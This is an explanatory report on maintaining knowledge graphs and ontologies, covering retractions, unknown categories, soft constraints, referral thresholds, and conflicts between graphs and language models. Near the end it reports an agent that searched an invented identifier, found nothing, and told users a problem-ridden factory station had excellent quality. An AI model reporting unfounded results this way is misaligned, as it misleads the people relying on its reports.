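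The Gene Ontology project now tracks every change at each release, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*. However, *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* warns that tools update their copies on different schedules, so researchers can use old annotations without realising it. A checklist in *Problems With GO Enrichment as an Endpoint for Ecological Omics Interpretation* asks researchers to report the ontology release and the source and date of the annotations, so that others can at least repeat the analysis with a newer edition.

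### Keeping the reasons for each conclusion

A truth maintenance system stores the reasons for each conclusion so that software can withdraw the conclusion if those reasons no longer hold. Researchers developed the method in the 1970s for rule-based programs. According to *How to Evolve a Knowledge Graph?*, a text from the course CS520 Knowledge Graphs, most knowledge graphs still don't store such reasons, and their operators often recompute all derived facts after a change.

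A conclusion can have several independent sets of reasons, S₁ to Sₘ, each sufficient by itself. If D is the set of withdrawn facts, the conclusion stands if and only if

Sᵢ ∩ D = ∅ for at least one i

A conclusion stands as long as at least one set of facts supporting it contains no withdrawn fact. Suppose the hospital's system has concluded that a patient already receives treatment to stop smoking, because she uses varenicline spray and, separately, because she uses nicotine patches. After the split, the spray no longer counts, but the patches still support the conclusion, so the alert stays off. If a patient uses only the spray, the system withdraws the conclusion and the alert appears. Software that withdrew everything connected with D1 would show the first patient's doctor a false alert.

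Language models often make this mistake. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All ten chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models were right 93.1 per cent of the time. When the original candidate also had the highest score, they were right only 46.7 per cent of the time, because they tended to drop the conclusion along with the reason. Letting the models reason briefly in writing raised this to 74.5 per cent. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Software that stores the reasons, however, can apply the formula without error.

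The stored reasons must be correct, which is hard to ensure when a language model supplies them. In Choudhary's experiment, Claude Sonnet recorded the evidence for each item as it built the graph. To check these records, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. The table shows how often the records and the model's answers agreed after the 61 retractions and after a second test that withdrew one type of relation.

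| Item in the graph | Agreement after retractions | Agreement after withdrawing a relation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision that two names mean the same thing | 68% | 85% |
| Summary, with one list of evidence for the whole text | 33% | 36% |
| Sentence in a summary, with its own list | 100% | 88% |

Most errors were failures to remove content. A summary contains several claims, and evidence for one sentence was enough to keep the whole summary. Asking for evidence for each sentence largely solved this.

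Users' search results also improved. Before any cleanup, 32.2 per cent of 300 test queries returned something that depended on a retracted paper. Deleting only the claims taken directly from those papers lowered the share to 28.0 per cent. Using the recorded reasons, but not relying on them for summaries, lowered it to 0.4 per cent. These figures come from a small graph, in which the retractions affected only 21 name decisions and seven summaries. The check also measures whether the model would repeat a conclusion, which it might do from memory even if no remaining source supports it.

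A system should keep a record of the conclusions it withdraws. As *PACMI* (2026), a paper on agents' memory, points out, a superseded record is still the right answer to a question about the past. A bank that deleted Hayat Tahrir al-Sham from its records in 2026 couldn't explain why it had blocked a payment in 2025. It should add an end date to the entry instead. The dates also have to be precise enough to show the order of events. Polleres and colleagues distinguish graphs that record every edit from graphs that publish occasional snapshots. With one snapshot each January, an auditor could see that the UN had removed the group during 2026, but not whether a payment in March came before or after the removal.

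A system shouldn't discard everything it holds on a subject when one fact changes. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a travel plan. A later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate the plan, but a new destination can invalidate advice that depended on the old one.

### Letting the system answer "none of these"

A system needs separate answers for "the information is missing" and "the information is there, but no concept fits". Missing information calls for another test or question. If no concept fits, a person should check whether the ontology needs a new one.

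*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs faults in simulated factories. A language model proposes explanations for a fault, and a checker marks each explanation's conditions as true, false or, when information is missing, unknown. The checker rejects an explanation if any condition is false and confirms it only if all are true. In medium-sized factories, the agent repaired 83 per cent of the faults and made an average of 2.4 wrong repairs per task, compared with 67 per cent and 11.9 for the best alternative. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the "unknown" value.

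Some of the tasks involved a type of fault that the maintenance records never mentioned, which is closer to a missing category. The agent had no advantage on these faults. It repaired 75, 100 and 92 per cent of them in small, medium and large factories, against 75, 100 and 100 per cent for the best alternative. Another system in the comparison, NeSyC, made no wrong repairs but also repaired nothing, so counting only errors can make an overly cautious system look safe.

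A soft constraint lets strong evidence outweigh a rule. For example, the rule "varenicline comes only as tablets" could multiply the probability of the nasal spray by 0.1 instead of setting it to zero. With the original readings of 0.70 for the spray, 0.20 for tablets and 0.10 for another drug, the spray's probability would be 0.07/0.37, or 0.19, and tablets would still rank first. With a clearer reading of 0.97 for the spray, its probability would be 0.76 and it would rank first. A soft constraint can't guarantee that every output satisfies the rule, so the system should refer cases to a person when the network's reading strongly conflicts with the rule.

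The number of cases to refer depends on how serious each type of error is. Suppose 10,000 records a month include 50 cases of a condition that the ontology lacks, and the system gives every record a novelty score. Scores for familiar cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores for the new cases have a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation.

| Refer scores above | Needless referrals | New cases referred | New cases missed |
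|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,579 | 42 | 8 |
| 1.7 | 443 | 31 | 19 |
| 2 | 226 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 42 |

Let p be the probability that a record is new, r the time a review takes, and m the harm of missing a new case, measured in lost time. Referring a record for review is worthwhile when p × m > r, or p > r/m. If a review takes ten minutes and a missed case does as much harm as 500 lost minutes, the system should refer any record with more than a 2 per cent probability of being new, which corresponds to a score of about 1.7 in this example.

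How much a missed case matters depends on what the referrals are for. If the hospital only wants to discover that a new condition exists, 25 new cases among 251 referrals may well be enough, and staff can search for the others afterwards. But missing 25 patients is unacceptable if each one urgently needs different treatment.

### When a knowledge graph and a language model disagree

Many systems retrieve facts from a knowledge graph or ontology and add them to a language model's prompt, but these facts may differ from what the model learned in training. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) tested the effect of adding an ontology in 1,800 runs across 50 business tasks and three models. For the main model, Claude Sonnet 4, the average score rose from 0.58 to 0.77. The gain was largest in areas the model knew least about, such as Vietnamese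 banking, where the score rose from 0.47 to 0.76.

On some familiar subjects, the ontology made answers worse. The score for a question about payment card security fell from 1.00 to 0.42, and the score for one about the "combined ratio", a standard measure in insurance, fell from 0.81 to 0.50. These were the most extreme results among 50 tasks, each run three times. Given plain text from the same source documents, the model scored 1.00 and 0.93 on these questions, so conflicting facts are an unlikely cause. The structured version was about 50% longer than the plain text and full of headings and labels, which may have distracted the model.

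Tuan and Sanyal suggest adding only information the model is unlikely to have learned. That could work for stable facts but is risky for those that change. A model trained before October 2026 may have high confidence that M72.2 covers plantar fasciitis, and a system that relied on this confidence would leave out the correction. For codes, sanctions and other facts that change by official decision, the system should always retrieve the current entry.

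The experiment can't show what happens when the ontology is out of date, because the researchers used that same ontology as the source of the reference answers. An answer that correctly contradicted an old entry would have lost points. A fairer test would change some facts in the world, update either the graph or the model's training data but not both, and measure how often the system picks the current version.

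Dates and sources make conflicts between a model and a knowledge graph easier to settle. If a model describes Hayat Tahrir al-Sham as under UN sanctions and the graph cites the removal notice of 27 February 2026, the two statements may describe different dates. If the graph's latest source is from 2021 and a recent document contradicts it, the system should check the official sanctions list before answering. The operator should supply the end date of the model's training data, because models often get it wrong.

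The simplest safeguard against invented identifiers is to make the model choose them from the ontology. Chethan describes an agent that was asked about faults at a factory's bonding station. It searched for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4. The search found nothing, and the agent reported excellent quality at the station, which had the most quality problems on the line that week. In an experiment with 72 tool calls, the model invented 43 per cent of the identifiers when it could enter any text and none when it had to choose from the ontology's list.

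The zero follows from the design, since a model can't invent an identifier if the software accepts only listed ones. The model can still choose the wrong station, and if the list is out of date, it can't choose a newer station. The list therefore needs a "none of these" option.

### New concepts proposed by agents

Tuan and Sanyal also propose a way for agents to extend an ontology. An agent would collect concepts it repeatedly fails to recognise and suggest additions. Experts would approve or reject each suggestion, and the system would record where each approved addition came from. The paper describes this process but doesn't implement it. Other work from 2026 has tested parts of it.

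| Work | What it tested | What it proposes or leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Tuan and Sanyal | Adding an ontology to a model's prompt | Checking answers against the ontology, and new concepts with expert approval |
| Lee and colleagues | A model proposes rules and software checks them | New types of entity, and expert approval |
| Choudhary | Withdrawing sources from a graph that a model built | A human check that the remaining sources support what the graph keeps |
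| Chethan | Limiting identifiers to those in the ontology | Larger and more varied factories |

The OntoAct results suggest that automatic checks could save reviewers time. In medium-sized factories, the agent considered an average of 3.4 possible faults per task, and the true fault was among them in 32 of 36 tasks. The best alternative considered nine and included the true fault in 24. But the software checked proposals against types and relations that people had defined in advance, so it could accept a new rule about pumps but could not identify a kind of machine that nobody had described.

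Mathematics has a stronger check than medicine because programs can verify proofs. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proposes new intermediate results and verifies its proofs in the language Lean. No program can verify in this way that a group of patients has a new disease, so that decision still needs experts and evidence from outside the system.

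Repetition alone is weak evidence for a new concept. An agent that keeps searching for "BOND-1" might propose it as a missing station, even though its only evidence is its own repeated mistake. A useful proposal would include a definition, typical cases, similar cases that don't belong, the nearest existing concepts and the derived statements it would change. Before approval, two experts could independently apply the concept to the same sample. If they often disagreed, the definition would need more work, even if the examples looked convincing.

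An agent may never propose a rare but important concept, such as a serious condition with three cases a year, because such cases are too infrequent. People therefore still need a way to request new concepts directly.

### How often to revise

Auditors, statisticians and organisations that exchange data all have reasons to want a stable ontology. An auditor needs to know which definitions applied when a system made a decision, which is mainly a reason to keep old versions. An auditor can rerun a hospital's decision from 2024 if the hospital has stored the ontology, rules and model from that date.

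A better argument for keeping an ontology stable is that results remain comparable over time. The influenza data in the gene study stayed the same, but the conclusions changed with the edition of the ontology. A statistician who compared results from 2010 and 2012 could have mistaken the effect of an update for a new finding. Coding a sample under both editions can distinguish the two, but someone has to fund that work at every revision.

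Shared meaning is the hardest thing to preserve when revising an ontology, because organisations don't all update on the same day. If hospitals take up to 30 days to install a release, a yearly release leaves them using different editions for about a month each year. With monthly releases, they would always be using different editions.

However, delaying a release leaves known errors in use. Researchers who studied influenza before 2012 could have discarded good data because the annotations did not reflect decades of existing knowledge. Frequent releases are also smaller, so a new fault is easier to trace to the edit that caused it.

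A reasonable compromise is to keep a stable core and add provisional concepts between scheduled releases. Each provisional concept should sit under one existing concept, so that totals at the higher level stay comparable. For example, medetomidine withdrawal could have been a provisional concept under withdrawal from other drugs. Loeys-Dietz syndrome would have been harder to add because its cases were split between two categories. A change of that kind alters the hierarchy, and Pernisch and colleagues found nearly all the impact in hierarchy changes. It should therefore usually wait for a scheduled release and a full trial run.
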